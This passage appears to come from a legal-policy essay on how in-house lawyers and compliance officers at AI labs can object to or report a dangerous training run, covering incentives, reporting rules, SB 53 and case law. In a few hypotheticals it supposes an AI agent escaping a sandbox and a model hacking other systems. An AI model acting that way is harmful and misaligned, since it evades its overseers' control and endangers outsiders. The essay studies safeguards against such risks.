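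Managers can also avoid lawyers who get in the way. In *Law Firms Face Hurdles Advising In-House Depts. On AI Risks* (Martinson, 2025), Filipp Kofman, a law firm partner who advises companies on adopting AI tools, says that lawyers who become an impediment risk "getting sidestepped altogether in this race to deploy". He was talking about companies that buy AI, but companies that build it are in at least as much of a hurry.

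Kim replies that Hamermesh considers only one of four ways lawyers learn about misconduct, which is informal talk with the people responsible. Lawyers can also learn about it from those people through formal channels, or from others through either informal talk or formal channels. A lawyer whom executives distrusted would still learn from reports, records and conversations with other employees.

AI labs keep unusually detailed records of what their models do, which supports Kim's argument. The June 27 alert at OpenAI came from a monitoring tool, and a lawyer could have read it without being friendly with any of the staff. But logs record only what has already happened. The plan for next month's training run may be unwritten and known to only a few people, so the loss Hamermesh predicts would be greatest at the planning stage, when an objection could do the most good.

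Kim also doubts that independence would turn lawyers into cops. Even under her reforms, directors could fire the general counsel, and lawyers would still feel pressure to be team players. Auditors are supposed to be far more independent than lawyers, and since 1995 a statute has required them to tell the securities regulator about violations that a client fails to correct. By 2003 they had reported 29 violations, though nearly 12,000 companies were registered with the regulator at the end of 1999. This is a good answer to Hamermesh, but it also gives less reason to expect much from Kim's own reforms, because if formal independence barely changes how auditors behave, it may not make lawyers much braver either.

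Hamermesh proposed milder measures, such as encouraging the chief executive to consult independent directors about the general counsel's selection and pay, and having those directors meet regularly in private with the general counsel. Kim thinks measures that only "encourage" will do little. The private meetings seem worth having anyway, since 44% of the 1,216 in-house lawyers in a 2003 survey she cites thought their companies needed to give them better access to the board.

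Cal Corporate Law's *Why I Believe Professor Kim Is Asking The Wrong Question About Gatekeepers*, by a practising lawyer, objects on principle that a gatekeeper has responsibilities beyond the client, which creates a conflict of interest. The objection is weak when the lawyer is stopping something that would also ruin the company, but serious when a project is legal, profitable and dangerous only to outsiders, because the lawyer then has to choose between the client and the public. If the company's charter includes the public's benefit, the conflict is smaller but still exists.

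### Enron's lawyers

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after hiding losses and debts through partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Some of its in-house lawyers had been worried, and in September 2000 one of them, Stuart Zisman, warned in a memo that a set of these deals might make people think Enron was falsifying its accounts.

Jordan Mintz, the general counsel of Enron's finance group, reported to Fastow. He found that Jeffrey Skilling had left his signature line blank on the approval sheets for deals with Fastow's partnerships. In May 2001, Mintz wrote to Skilling, who had become chief executive that year, asking him to sign, but Skilling never did. Mintz told Congress the next year that senior colleagues had advised him not to press the matter because Skilling was fond of Fastow. Mintz also hired an outside law firm to review the arrangements.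 Much of the damage had been done by then, and his efforts did not save the company.

Another in-house lawyer, Kristina Mordaunt, put about $5,800 into a partnership connected to Fastow and received about $1 million within months, according to an investigation by Enron's board. Few companies offer their lawyers such deals, but shares in a fast-growing company can also make a lawyer's wealth depend on a project the lawyer is supposed to question.

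Heineman says a lawyer with a bad chief executive and a bad board should resign. Resigning would have protected Mintz's integrity, but it would have stopped the partnerships only if his departure had alarmed someone with power. Hamermesh's worry about trust seems irrelevant here, because Enron's executives had little reason to fear their lawyers, and the lawyers still didn't stop them.

Enron is also a difficult case for Kim, whose main reform would have made a committee of independent directors responsible for the lawyers. She quotes Jeffrey Gordon, another law professor, to show that good practices on paper can fail. Enron had independent directors and specialised committees, yet Gordon called its audit committee "somnolent if not supine". The board had already waived the company's code of conduct so that Fastow could run the partnerships. Mintz would have been better off under the directors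 than under Fastow, but he would have been asking them to reverse their own decision.

An AI lab can at least avoid putting a lawyer in Mintz's position by ensuring that nobody who advises a research team reports to the head of that team, though finding directors who will listen is harder.

### Four million dollars of unvested shares

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, and employees who leave early lose their unvested shares. Suppose an in-house lawyer has $4 million in unvested shares, and objecting to a training run carries a 30% risk of dismissal. Objecting then has an expected cost to the lawyer of $1.2 million. If staying silent carries a 2% chance of a $500,000 sanction, its expected cost is $10,000, so objecting is 120 times as expensive.

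These figures are invented, and 30% is probably too high for one well-founded objection from a trusted lawyer. But even at 3%, objecting would cost $120,000, or 12 times as much as silence. Raising the chance of a sanction wouldn't be enough in the original example, because even a certain penalty of $500,000 is less than $1.2 million. If the chance stayed at 2%, the sanction would have to be $60 million to make the two costs equal.

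A disaster would reduce the value of the lawyer's shares, but this gives the lawyer only a small financial reason to object. Suppose the run has a 5% chance of halving the share price, an expected loss to the lawyer of $100,000. If an objection would stop the run one time in three, objecting saves the lawyer about $33,000 on the shares and $10,000 in expected sanctions, far less than its expected cost of $1.2 million. A lawyer thinking only about money would much rather quietly ask the research director a question, at perhaps a 1% risk of dismissal and an expected cost of $40,000.

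A company could change this by letting a lawyer's shares vest in full if it dismisses the lawyer without serious cause. The lawyer would still lose a salary and perhaps some good references, but not the $4 million. Kim's limit on share-based pay would also help, but it may be harder for an AI lab to adopt, because a lab that pays everyone else in shares would have to offer its lawyers much more cash to keep them. The temptation is probably greatest just before a company goes public, which Anthropic was preparing to do in 2026.

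Adair Morse, Wei Wang and Serena Wu studied both the value of senior lawyers and the effect of their pay in *Executive Lawyers* (2016). Lawyers served as executives at 44% of the American companies in the study. They compared the change in breaches at companies that hired a lawyer into an executive position with the change at companies that didn't. To use invented numbers, if breaches fell from ten to four in the first group and from ten to nine in the second, the estimated effect of hiring a lawyer would be five fewer breaches.

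Hiring an executive lawyer was associated with 50% fewer compliance breaches and 32% fewer monitoring failures. A separate analysis estimated how much of the variation in companies' compliance, monitoring and business development was associated with the particular lawyer in the job. By this measure, lawyers mattered about half as much as chief executives. The gains in compliance were weaker where the lawyer's pay was tied more closely to business results, as one would expect when someone has two jobs and is paid mainly for one of them.

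A 50% reduction is large, and some of it may have other causes. A company that has just been through a scandal may hire a senior lawyer and clean up in several other ways. Its breaches might also have fallen without any intervention after an unusually bad year. Comparing it with other companies accounts for changes that affected all of them, but not for these two possibilities. The study also counts breaches of rules, so it can't show whether lawyers reduce dangerous work that is legal. Still, the study is the best reason to think that seniority matters, and that a lab's chief legal officer may be able to do what a product lawyer several levels down can't.

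### Where the compliance chief reports

Compliance officers face the same pressures, and people have argued for more than twenty years about who their boss should be. The hospital company Tenet Healthcare had put one person in charge of both legal affairs and compliance. LexisNexis' *Empowering the Chief Compliance Officer* (2013) quotes a 2003 letter in which Senator Charles Grassley told the company that anyone could "smell the stench of conflict". As part of a later settlement, the US health department required the drug company Pfizer to have its compliance chief report to the chief executive rather than the general counsel.

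The health department's inspector general took the same position in November 2023, in guidance for the whole health care industry. Under the guidance, the compliance officer should report to the chief executive or the board, and shouldn't lead or report to the legal or financial departments. The officer also shouldn't give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does, according to Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023). An AI lab can ignore the guidance because it is written for health care and, as Law360's *HHS Publishes New Federal Compliance Guidelines* (2023) notes, isn't binding. OpenAI's Compliance Counsel, who works alongside the legal department, seems to fit the guidance better than its Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance, who works inside that department.

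Separating compliance from legal makes sense because the two departments can want different things. After an AI agent escapes from a sandbox, the compliance officer may want a plain record that staff skipped a required check, while a lawyer preparing for a lawsuit may want as little as possible in writing. If the compliance officer works for the general counsel, the lawyer's preference will usually win, and the board may never learn that they disagreed.

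Donna Boehme, a compliance consultant and former in-house lawyer, made this argument in an open letter to Heineman, *The real "happy marriage" between the GC and compliance officer* (2012). Her example is Wal-Mart, where, according to press reports, top executives including the general counsel sent an investigation of suspected bribery in Mexico back to the Mexican unit's own general counsel, who was alleged to have authorised the bribes. The investigation closed without finding wrongdoing. Boehme thinks an independent compliance chief could have objected and gone to the board. That may be optimistic, since a compliance chief who reported to the same top executives might have stayed quiet too.

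Heineman (2010), in *Don't Divorce the GC and Compliance Officer*, argued that the compliance chief is critically important but should work under the general counsel. According to the Dutch legal site Advocatie, he called it "ludicrous" to suppose that the general counsel worries only about what is legal and the compliance chief about what is right. He would let the compliance chief go to the board when necessary. Boehme answers that in business, "access" to the board usually means asking one's boss for permission. She accepts that reporting to the general counsel sometimes works, but says this depends on having an unusually good one.

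Other bosses have drawbacks as well. An adviser writing in Compliance Week recalls a client whose compliance chief was moved from reporting to the general counsel to reporting to the chief operating officer. The chief operating officer felt he lacked the expertise to supervise the work, and later events suggested he might have been right. A chief executive has more authority than either, but at an AI lab is often the person who most wants the next model. In a survey that Corporate Compliance Insights describes, compliance officers who reported to the chief executive or the board rated their arrangement as the most effective. But they were rating their own standing in the company, not how often anyone stopped misconduct.

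The Compliance Week article separates administrative reporting, which covers daily supervision, goals and pay, from informational reporting, which covers who receives the officer's reports and presentations. This distinction could settle part of the dispute. Anthropic's AI compliance officer regularly briefs the board but reports administratively to the head of Integrity & Compliance. This arrangement helps when managers don't mind the board hearing about a danger. When they do mind, it matters more who can cut the officer's pay or fire her. A general counsel could still supervise her daily work if those two powers belonged only to a board committee.

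### Staff who believe in the mission

People at a safety-minded lab might be braver than Enron's lawyers because they took the job for different reasons. Aparna Sridhar, the Anthropic deputy general counsel whom Mehta interviewed in June 2026, looks for lawyers with what her team calls "appropriate openness to weirdness". She also says she would rather regulators understand the technology and make a decision she disagrees with than make one based on a misunderstanding. A lawyer who really believes this should find it easier to tell the board an unwelcome fact.

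Appealing to a shared mission is less hostile than accusing a research director of negligence. At a public benefit corporation, the appeal also concerns the interests of the lawyer's client, the company.

But belief in the mission doesn't remove the pressures Kim describes, and it may strengthen two of them. Someone who joined Anthropic because careful companies should be at the frontier of AI has already accepted the executives' best argument for continuing a risky run. It is also harder to disappoint colleagues who share an important purpose than colleagues who are there for the money. "Openness to weirdness" could also make a lawyer more willing to approve a strange plan.

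Planning to give the money away doesn't remove its influence either. Suppose the lawyer with $4 million of unvested shares intends to give 80% of them to charity. Her own expected loss from objecting falls from $1.2 million to $240,000, but the charities' expected loss is $960,000. If they work on something she cares about, such as preventing epidemics, she may feel that staying in the job and keeping quiet is the generous thing to do.

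Sridhar gives no example of her lawyers opposing the training or release of a model. That is unsurprising in sponsored content, and such an objection might well be privileged. A better test of the mission's effect would compare how lawyers and compliance officers at Anthropic and at a more conventional company behaved when they disagreed with leaders who wanted to go ahead, but no lab has published a record of how its staff behaved in such disagreements.

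## Duties to report inside the company and rights to report outside it

A lawyer who objects to a training run will usually start with the research director in charge of it. If the director won't stop the run, the lawyer can report up, which means taking the concern to higher levels of the company, as far as the board of directors. Reporting out means taking it to a regulator or another outsider. American lawyers have fairly strong duties to report up when a company is breaking the law, but much weaker rights to report out. In California, where most of the leading US labs have their headquarters, a lawyer who knows that a project could kill people must often keep that secret.

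### A training run past its threshold

Suppose a large lab in San Francisco has promised in its safety framework to pause training if a model exceeds a set score on hacking tests before two safeguards are in place. While advising on a new model, a product lawyer at the lab learns from a test report that the model has exceeded that score. One safeguard isn't ready, and training has continued for a week. The research director tells her that the team will add the safeguard before release.

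Because SB 53 makes the framework binding, the company is breaking the law. Under a vaguer framework, the run would be just as dangerous but probably legal. The table shows whom she and a compliance officer who isn't a lawyer may each tell in each case, under the rules that apply in California.

| Recipient | Lawyer, if the run breaks SB 53 | Lawyer, if the run is legal | Compliance officer who isn't a lawyer |
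|---|---|---|---|
| General counsel or board | Must, if the breach is likely to injure the company substantially; otherwise may | May | May; a senior officer must act on serious warning signs or pass them up |
| California's attorney general | May not, unless she is preventing a crime likely to kill or badly hurt someone | May not, unless she is preventing someone else's deadly crime | May, if the run breaks SB 53 or poses a catastrophic danger |
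| Federal securities regulator | May, if she advises on securities filings and a violation threatens investors with heavy losses | Usually may not | May, if she suspects a securities violation |
| A journalist | May not | May not | Her contract probably forbids it |

### Going up to the board

The American Bar Association writes model rules of professional conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts them, often with changes. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a company's lawyer has to act when all of these are true:

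- She knows what someone at the company is doing, intends to do or refuses to do.
- The matter relates to her work for the company.
- The conduct breaches a legal duty owed to the company, or breaks the law in a way that others might blame on the company.
- It is likely to injure the company substantially.

The lawyer must then do what is reasonably necessary in the company's best interest. Unless she reasonably believes it is unnecessary, she must refer the matter to a higher authority and, if it is serious enough, to the highest authority that can act for the company. The D.C. Bar explains in comments on its version of the rule that the highest authority is ordinarily the board.

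The product lawyer meets the knowledge requirement because she has read the test report. A colleague who had only heard a rumour about the score would not meet it, and Rule 1.13 does not require the colleague to investigate. The rule also would not clearly apply to a lawyer who negotiates the company's office leases and hears about the run at lunch, because the run is unrelated to her work.

California's rule requires less knowledge. Under the State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* (2018), the duty applies if the lawyer knows about the conduct and knows or reasonably should know that it is illegal and likely to injure the company. The product lawyer therefore couldn't defend her silence by saying she had never compared the score with the framework, if a competent lawyer in her position would have done so.

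The injury requirement may be harder to meet, because even the deaths of strangers count under the rule only to the extent that they would hurt the company. SB 53's fines are trivial for a leading lab, and if a fine were the only likely consequence, the lawyer would have no duty to tell anyone. She would have to point to a larger harm to the company, such as the cost of a model breaking into another company's systems, or a suit like the one California brought against OpenAI in November 2026. That suit makes the argument easier than it was a year earlier.

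According to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Risk Management New Reporting Up Requirements for Attorneys Representing Organizations*, California's former rule allowed lawyers to report up if there was either a violation or a likely substantial injury. The current rule, in force since November 2018, requires them to report up, but only if there is both.

If the training run is legal, the lawyer has no such duty. She may still go to the board, because a comment to California's rule lets her refer any matter she reasonably believes is important enough. Under the same comment, lawyers must ordinarily accept the company's decisions on policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk". She can warn the directors about a dangerous but legal run, but under her professional rules, whether to continue is their decision.

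In practice, a product lawyer several levels down will tell her supervisor, not the directors. Model Rule 5.2, which California has also adopted, lets a junior lawyer follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. If the general counsel reasonably replies that the test was faulty, or that "pause" allows the team to finish the current stage of training, the product lawyer has done her duty and the concern goes no further. The reporting rules are therefore better at getting a concern to the general counsel than to the board.

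A lawyer who believes the company fired her for reporting up must take reasonable steps to make sure the board learns of her dismissal. If the company is badly run, the directors might first hear about the training run this way.

### When the board lets the run continue

Under Model Rule 1.13, a lawyer may report a concern outside the company if the board has heard it and done nothing, it involves a clear violation of law, and she reasonably believes the violation is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially. She may reveal only what is needed to prevent that injury. This permission lets her protect the company from its own board, and any benefit to the public is incidental. A lawyer whom the company has hired to investigate or defend the suspected violation can't use it, even though she may know more about the violation than anyone else.

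The American Bar Association added this permission in 2003, after Enron and similar scandals, but some jurisdictions have declined to adopt it. The D.C. Bar notes that its own rule doesn't expand what a company's lawyer may disclose. California expressly forbids lawyers to reveal confidential information when they report up. If the board insists on breaking the law, a California lawyer can keep arguing or resign, and in some cases must resign.

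A separate provision of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, *Rule 1.6*, says a lawyer may reveal what she reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". She may do so even if nobody is committing a crime and she hasn't gone to the board first.

In the association's own example, which the Oregon State Bar quotes, a client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is "a present and substantial risk" that someone who drinks the water will contract a life-threatening disease. A substantial risk of harm can therefore be enough to meet the "reasonably certain" standard.

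It is probably still more than the product lawyer could show. The rule depends on how likely the harm is, not on how many people would die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the waste has a 30% chance of killing one person, while the training run has a 1% chance of leading to an escape that kills 1,000. The run has the higher expected number of deaths, 10 compared with 0.3, but a 1% risk may not be "substantial". The lawyer would also be relying on a hacking score that researchers disagree about how to interpret, whereas doctors know roughly what a given poison does.

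Flatt's *Disclosing the Danger* proposes that many states' versions of this kind of rule could permit, or even require, lawyers to disclose a less direct danger, their clients' greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions are very likely to hurt someone, although each client contributes only a small share. A single AI company might cause all of the harm from a dangerous model, but that harm may well never happen. So even if Flatt is right about emissions, a lawyer at an AI lab would need a different argument to persuade a disciplinary panel that a small chance of many deaths counts as a substantial risk.

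A few states require disclosure rather than only permitting it. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* explains that Illinois lawyers "shall" reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. This duty lets a lawyer tell an angry chief executive that she had no choice, but it also gives a nervous lawyer more reason not to ask how dangerous a project is.

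### California requires a crime

California's rule is much narrower. Section 6068(e) of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a lawyer to preserve a client's secrets "at every peril to himself or herself". Its one exception lets a lawyer disclose what she reasonably believes is necessary to prevent a criminal act that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The harm only has to be "likely", which is easier to show than "reasonably certain", but the act has to be a crime.

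Violating SB 53 doesn't by itself meet the exception, because the law's penalties are civil. The product lawyer may know that her company is violating a California safety law and believe that the violation could kill people, yet still be forbidden to tell the state's attorney general, who enforces that law. The gap is smaller in older industries. For example, federal law makes it a crime not to report many toxic spills, so a California lawyer whose client was hiding one could often use the exception. California's legislature could similarly make the most dangerous violations of SB 53 crimes, without changing any rule about lawyers.

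The 1962 Minnesota case *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* involved a lawful secret that could have killed someone. After a car crash, a doctor working for the defence examined the injured young man, David Spaulding, and found a life-threatening bulge in his aorta. Spaulding and his own doctor didn't know about it. The defence lawyers settled the case for $6,500 without telling him, and he learned of the danger about two years later from a routine examination. The state's supreme court let him reopen the settlement but accepted that the lawyers may have had no duty to warn him. Today's Model Rule would have allowed them to tell him, but California's rule probably wouldn't have, because nobody was committing a crime.

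One crime a California lawyer might be able to argue that a reckless training run threatens is involuntary manslaughter. In California, gross carelessness that kills someone can be involuntary manslaughter even if the activity itself is legal. The power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of it in 2020, after its equipment started a wildfire. But PG&E's fire had already killed people, whereas the lawyer would be risking her licence on a prediction that the training run will kill someone and that a jury would then find the company criminally negligent.

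The crime could also be committed by someone other than the lawyer's client, since California's comments discuss criminal acts by non-clients. If a lab is about to release a model that would help users make biological weapons, an attack with those weapons would clearly be a crime. The lawyer would have to believe that such an attack was likely and that speaking out was necessary to prevent it. The exception is therefore probably more useful against the release of a model that criminals could misuse than against a training run that might go wrong by accident.

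A lawyer who qualifies for the exception must first, where it is reasonable, try to persuade the company to change course and tell it that she may disclose the information. She may then reveal only what is necessary, and California's comments treat disclosure as ordinarily a last resort. She can disclose anonymously, to the police or to a potential victim. Afterwards she will nearly always have to seek to withdraw from representing the company, which for an employee means giving up her job. She may also choose not to disclose, and the bar can't discipline her for that.

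If she doesn't qualify, she can still try to persuade the company to let her disclose the danger. Executives who won't stop a run might agree to tell a regulator about it, particularly if they expect the regulator to find out anyway.

California defends its rule with the main argument for privilege, that people would tell lawyers less without secrecy. According to the state's comments, "almost all clients follow the advice given". But the exception matters only when a client has heard the advice and rejected it. Defenders of strict secrecy can answer that clients decide how much to confide before they know whether they will like the advice, so a wider exception might keep even cooperative clients from confiding.

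That is less plausible for an AI lab than for a frightened individual, because a lab can't sign contracts, answer subpoenas or sell shares without lawyers who know a good deal about its work. The American Bar Association dropped its own requirement of a crime in 2002, and most states now allow disclosure without one. Companies there still consult lawyers, though nobody seems to have measured whether they confide less. California has already accepted that "the overriding value of life" can outweigh secrecy, and it is hard to see why a life should matter less when the threat to it is legal.

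### Lawyers for listed companies

Lawyers who work on a listed company's securities filings have further duties. After Enron, Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to make lawyers report evidence of violations to senior people in the company and, if that failed, to its highest authority. The SEC recounted this order when it issued the resulting rules, *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), which lawyers usually call Part 205.

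Part 205 covers listed companies and those with a registration statement on file, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Most of the leading labs now qualify:

- Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been listed for many years.
- SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Part 205 also reaches subsidiaries when a lawyer works for them on the listed parent's behalf.
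- Anthropic (2026) filed its registration statement on October 26, which brought the company under Part 205 that day. It listed on Nasdaq in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
- OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June but had not decided when to list, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). The SEC generally treats a draft as submitted, not filed, so Part 205 probably won't cover OpenAI until it files publicly.

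Part 205 applies to a lawyer at a covered company only if she deals with the SEC on the company's behalf or gives securities-law advice about what goes into its filings. A product lawyer who only helps researchers does neither, but Part 205 applies to her if she also advises on whether Anthropic's description of its safety framework to investors complies with securities law.

She then has to act on less than she would under Rule 1.13, which requires her to know about a violation. Credible evidence is enough if it would make it unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to think a material violation reasonably likely. She must report the evidence at once to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer has to look into it and tell her the result. If she doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the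 board's audit committee or other independent directors. She can go straight to them if she reasonably believes that telling the executives would be futile.

The violation can be of securities law, of a fiduciary duty (such as a director's duty of loyalty to the company), or of a "similar" federal or state law. It is unclear whether breaking SB 53 is similar enough. The lawyer has a stronger case if the company tells investors that it follows its framework while continuing a run that breaches it, because the statement may be misleading under securities law. If the run is legal and the company has described it honestly, Part 205 will usually not require her to report anything.

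A company can satisfy the rules without stopping the run. With the consent of the board or a suitable committee, it can hire a lawyer who then advises that the company has a "colorable" defence, meaning one that isn't frivolous. Training could continue on that basis, although some directors would at least have heard about the concern. A junior lawyer complies by telling her supervisor, who then has to take the matter further. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, complained in a 2022 speech that the agency had barely enforced these duties in nearly twenty years.

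Part 205 also lets the lawyer give the SEC, without the company's consent, the information needed to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. Danger to other people's lives isn't a ground for disclosure under Part 205, though a disaster that killed many people would probably also cause that kind of financial injury. For a California lawyer, this permission conflicts with section 6068(e). The SEC maintains that its rules prevail and that states can't discipline a lawyer who follows them in good faith. Lawyers have disputed for years whether a federal rule that only permits disclosure can override a state rule that forbids it, so the product lawyer should probably hire her own lawyer before relying on the federal permission.

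### What a compliance officer may do

A compliance officer who isn't a lawyer doesn't answer to a bar association, and section 6068(e) doesn't apply to her. She owes the company confidentiality under her contract and can't waive its legal privilege, but neither obligation is as strict as a lawyer's duty. She also isn't required by any professional rule to take concerns to the board.

If she is senior enough, Delaware law may do so instead. McDonald's shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery held in that case that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. An officer must make a good-faith effort to learn about problems in her own area, and must deal with warning signs there or report them upward.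 She may also have to report a glaring problem outside her area. Laster thought that a chief compliance officer's area would probably be the whole company.

The ruling matters to AI labs because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. A chief compliance officer at either company who learned that training had continued past a threshold, and deliberately ignored it, might be personally liable. Carelessness wouldn't be enough, because liability requires bad faith. Delaware courts have also mostly applied oversight duties to lawbreaking and have been reluctant to extend them to ordinary business risks, so the duty would be much weaker if the training run were legal. Laster dismissed the McDonald's suit on other grounds several weeks after the ruling, and Fairhurst never faced a trial.

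Many compliance officers are not officers under Delaware law. Anthropic's AI compliance officer, who is at least two levels below the chief executive, is probably an ordinary employee. Her job would still include telling her superiors about a breach, but a shareholder is unlikely to sue her for failing to do so.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which certain employees can report anonymously. It is open to those whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that the law requires developers to report. An AI compliance officer very likely qualifies, and a product lawyer might, depending on how much of her work concerns those risks.

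An employee can use the internal reporting channel if she believes in good faith that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, so this is one of the few routes designed for reporting a training run that is legal but could be deadly. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

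If reports arrive evenly and the company passes them on at the end of each quarter, the directors hear about a concern after six or seven weeks on average and three months at worst, by which time the run may be over. Someone in the company should read the report much sooner, but that may be the manager who approved the run. Anonymity also offers less protection if only eight people have seen the test score. For an urgent concern, a compliance officer who already briefs the board would do better to call a director.

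The two professions differ most in what they can tell the state. SB 53 forbids a developer to prevent covered employees from taking the same concerns to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The compliance officer may therefore report the run if it breaks SB 53 or if it poses a catastrophic danger as the law narrowly defines it. Anthropic's AI compliance officer works in Dublin, so she may also be able to report in Europe. In November 2025, the European AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

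An in-house lawyer can safely use the internal channel, because her information stays with the client. Reporting to the attorney general is riskier, because SB 53 doesn't clearly lift her duty of confidentiality and California's general whistleblower law expressly preserves lawyer-client privilege.

A compliance officer can also go to the SEC if she suspects a securities violation, but she may not be paid for it. The SEC normally gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. On a $50 million penalty, that is $5 million to $15 million. Its rules generally exclude information that compliance and internal audit staff obtain through their jobs. There are three exceptions:

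- She reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- She reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since she told her supervisor, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or the audit committee.

A compliance officer can still report despite the exclusion, which only limits her award. The exclusion is sensible because an officer who could earn $15 million by reporting a violation would have a reason to let it grow instead of fixing it. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit or compliance duties who had reported internally and then waited 120 days while the company did nothing. But 120 days is longer than many training runs, so an officer worried about a dangerous run would have to rely on the exception for preventing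 injury to investors or give up on an award.

Many compliance officers are also lawyers, and their position is less certain. California's duty of confidentiality covers information that a lawyer acquires "by virtue of the representation", so someone with a law licence who only runs compliance checks can argue that she isn't representing anyone. That is harder to argue if she works in the legal department, as OpenAI's Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance does. Even if she isn't a lawyer but works there under a lawyer's direction, the company may claim privilege over much of what she knows. A lab that wants a staff member to be free to warn the state about a dangerous run should therefore give the compliance post to a non-lawyer and keep it outside the legal department.

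## What objecting costs and what silence costs

A lawyer at an AI lab who objects to a dangerous training run risks her job, while one who keeps quiet usually risks very little. Lawmakers can narrow that gap by making companies pay when they fire someone for objecting, or by penalising people who saw a danger and said nothing. American courts have been slow to make companies pay for firing lawyers who object, and regulators have penalised silence mainly in finance.

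### A lawyer who could not sue

Roger Balla was general counsel of Gambro, an Illinois company that distributed kidney dialysis equipment made by a German affiliate. In July 1985, the affiliate warned that some dialyzers, the filters that clean a patient's blood, did not perform as labeled and could leave patients dangerously ill. Balla told Gambro's president to reject the shipment, and the president did. A week later, the president decided to sell the filters after all, to a new customer "who buys only on price". Balla said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale. The president fired him on September 4. Balla reported the shipment to the Food and Drug Administration the next day, and the agency seized it.

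Balla sued Gambro for $22 million. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court accepted that the company seemed to have fired him in retaliation and against clear public policy. An ordinary employee could have sued on those facts, but the court held that Balla couldn't because he was Gambro's lawyer. Justice Clark, writing for the majority, gave three main reasons. Illinois already required lawyers to reveal information to prevent deaths, so he reasoned that the public was safe without a right to sue. Companies might confide less in lawyers who could later use what they had heard in a lawsuit. And it would be wrong to make a company pay because its lawyer obeyed professional rules, since lawyers know that those rules will sometimes cost them money.

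The first reason holds only if lawyers follow the rules whatever the consequences for them. Justice Charles Freeman, whose dissent Justia publishes with the ruling, thought this "simply ignores reality", because lawyers too have families to support and can talk themselves out of a duty. He also answered the second reason well, arguing that a right to sue would discourage only companies that meant to go ahead after their lawyer had told them the plan was illegal, and he saw no reason to help them.

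The ruling also matters for compliance officers. Balla was also Gambro's manager of regulatory affairs, a job a non-lawyer had held before him. He argued that he had learned of the faulty filters in that job and should have an ordinary employee's rights. The court found the two jobs too intertwined to separate. In a state that follows this reasoning, an AI lab's compliance officer may have less protection if she has a law licence, particularly if she also gives legal advice.

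Illinois courts have kept to the rule. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm, fired Susan Ausman, a lawyer, in January 2002. She sued and asked the courts to overrule *Balla* if it barred her suit. The Illinois Appellate Court upheld the dismissal of her suit. Courts elsewhere are divided, according to ACC, an association of in-house lawyers.

Some courts have rejected in-house lawyers' retaliation claims because warning the company is part of their job. *Retaliatory Discharge*, a law review article, discusses *Kidwell v. Sybaritic*, in which a Minnesota appeals court held that the state's whistleblower law didn't protect an in-house lawyer fired for reporting illegal conduct to senior management. In 2010, Minnesota's supreme court declined to adopt a blanket rule excluding reports made as part of an employee's job, but it still ruled against the lawyer. Such a rule would leave compliance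 officers with almost no protection, since nearly every warning they give is part of their job.

Balla stopped the sale only by going to a regulator that could seize the product. Lawyers at an AI lab would have more trouble finding a regulator with that kind of power. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's emergency office has no clear power to make a developer change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

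### What California gives a dismissed lawyer

California's supreme court took a different view three years after *Balla*. General Dynamics, a defence contractor, had fired Andrew Rose, an in-house lawyer with 14 years at the company. Rose said the real reasons included his investigation of staff drug use and his advice that the company might owe several hundred million dollars in back pay. The company replied that a client may dismiss its lawyer at any time for any reason.

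In *General Dynamics Corp. v. Superior Court* (1994), the court agreed that a client may fire its lawyer, but held that it may sometimes have to pay damages for doing so. Justice Arabian wrote that in-house lawyers depend on one employer as completely as any other employee does, and face more pressure than outside lawyers to bend their professional rules. He called resignation, the remedy the Illinois court preferred, "illusory". He thought that without some right to sue, senior lawyers facing an unethical demand "will almost always find silence the better part of valor".

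*General Dynamics* gave in-house lawyers only a narrow right to sue over being fired. A lawyer can sue if the company fired her for doing something that a professional rule or statute required, or for refusing to do something that it forbade. If the rule merely permitted what she did, she can sue only if a non-lawyer could have sued over the same firing and some rule or statute specifically lifted her duty of confidentiality. The trial court must dismiss the case if she can't prove it without revealing privileged information, although judges can seal documents and close hearings to avoid dismissal. The Daily Journal noted 25 years later that *General Dynamics* was still the California Supreme Court's most recent ruling on the subject.

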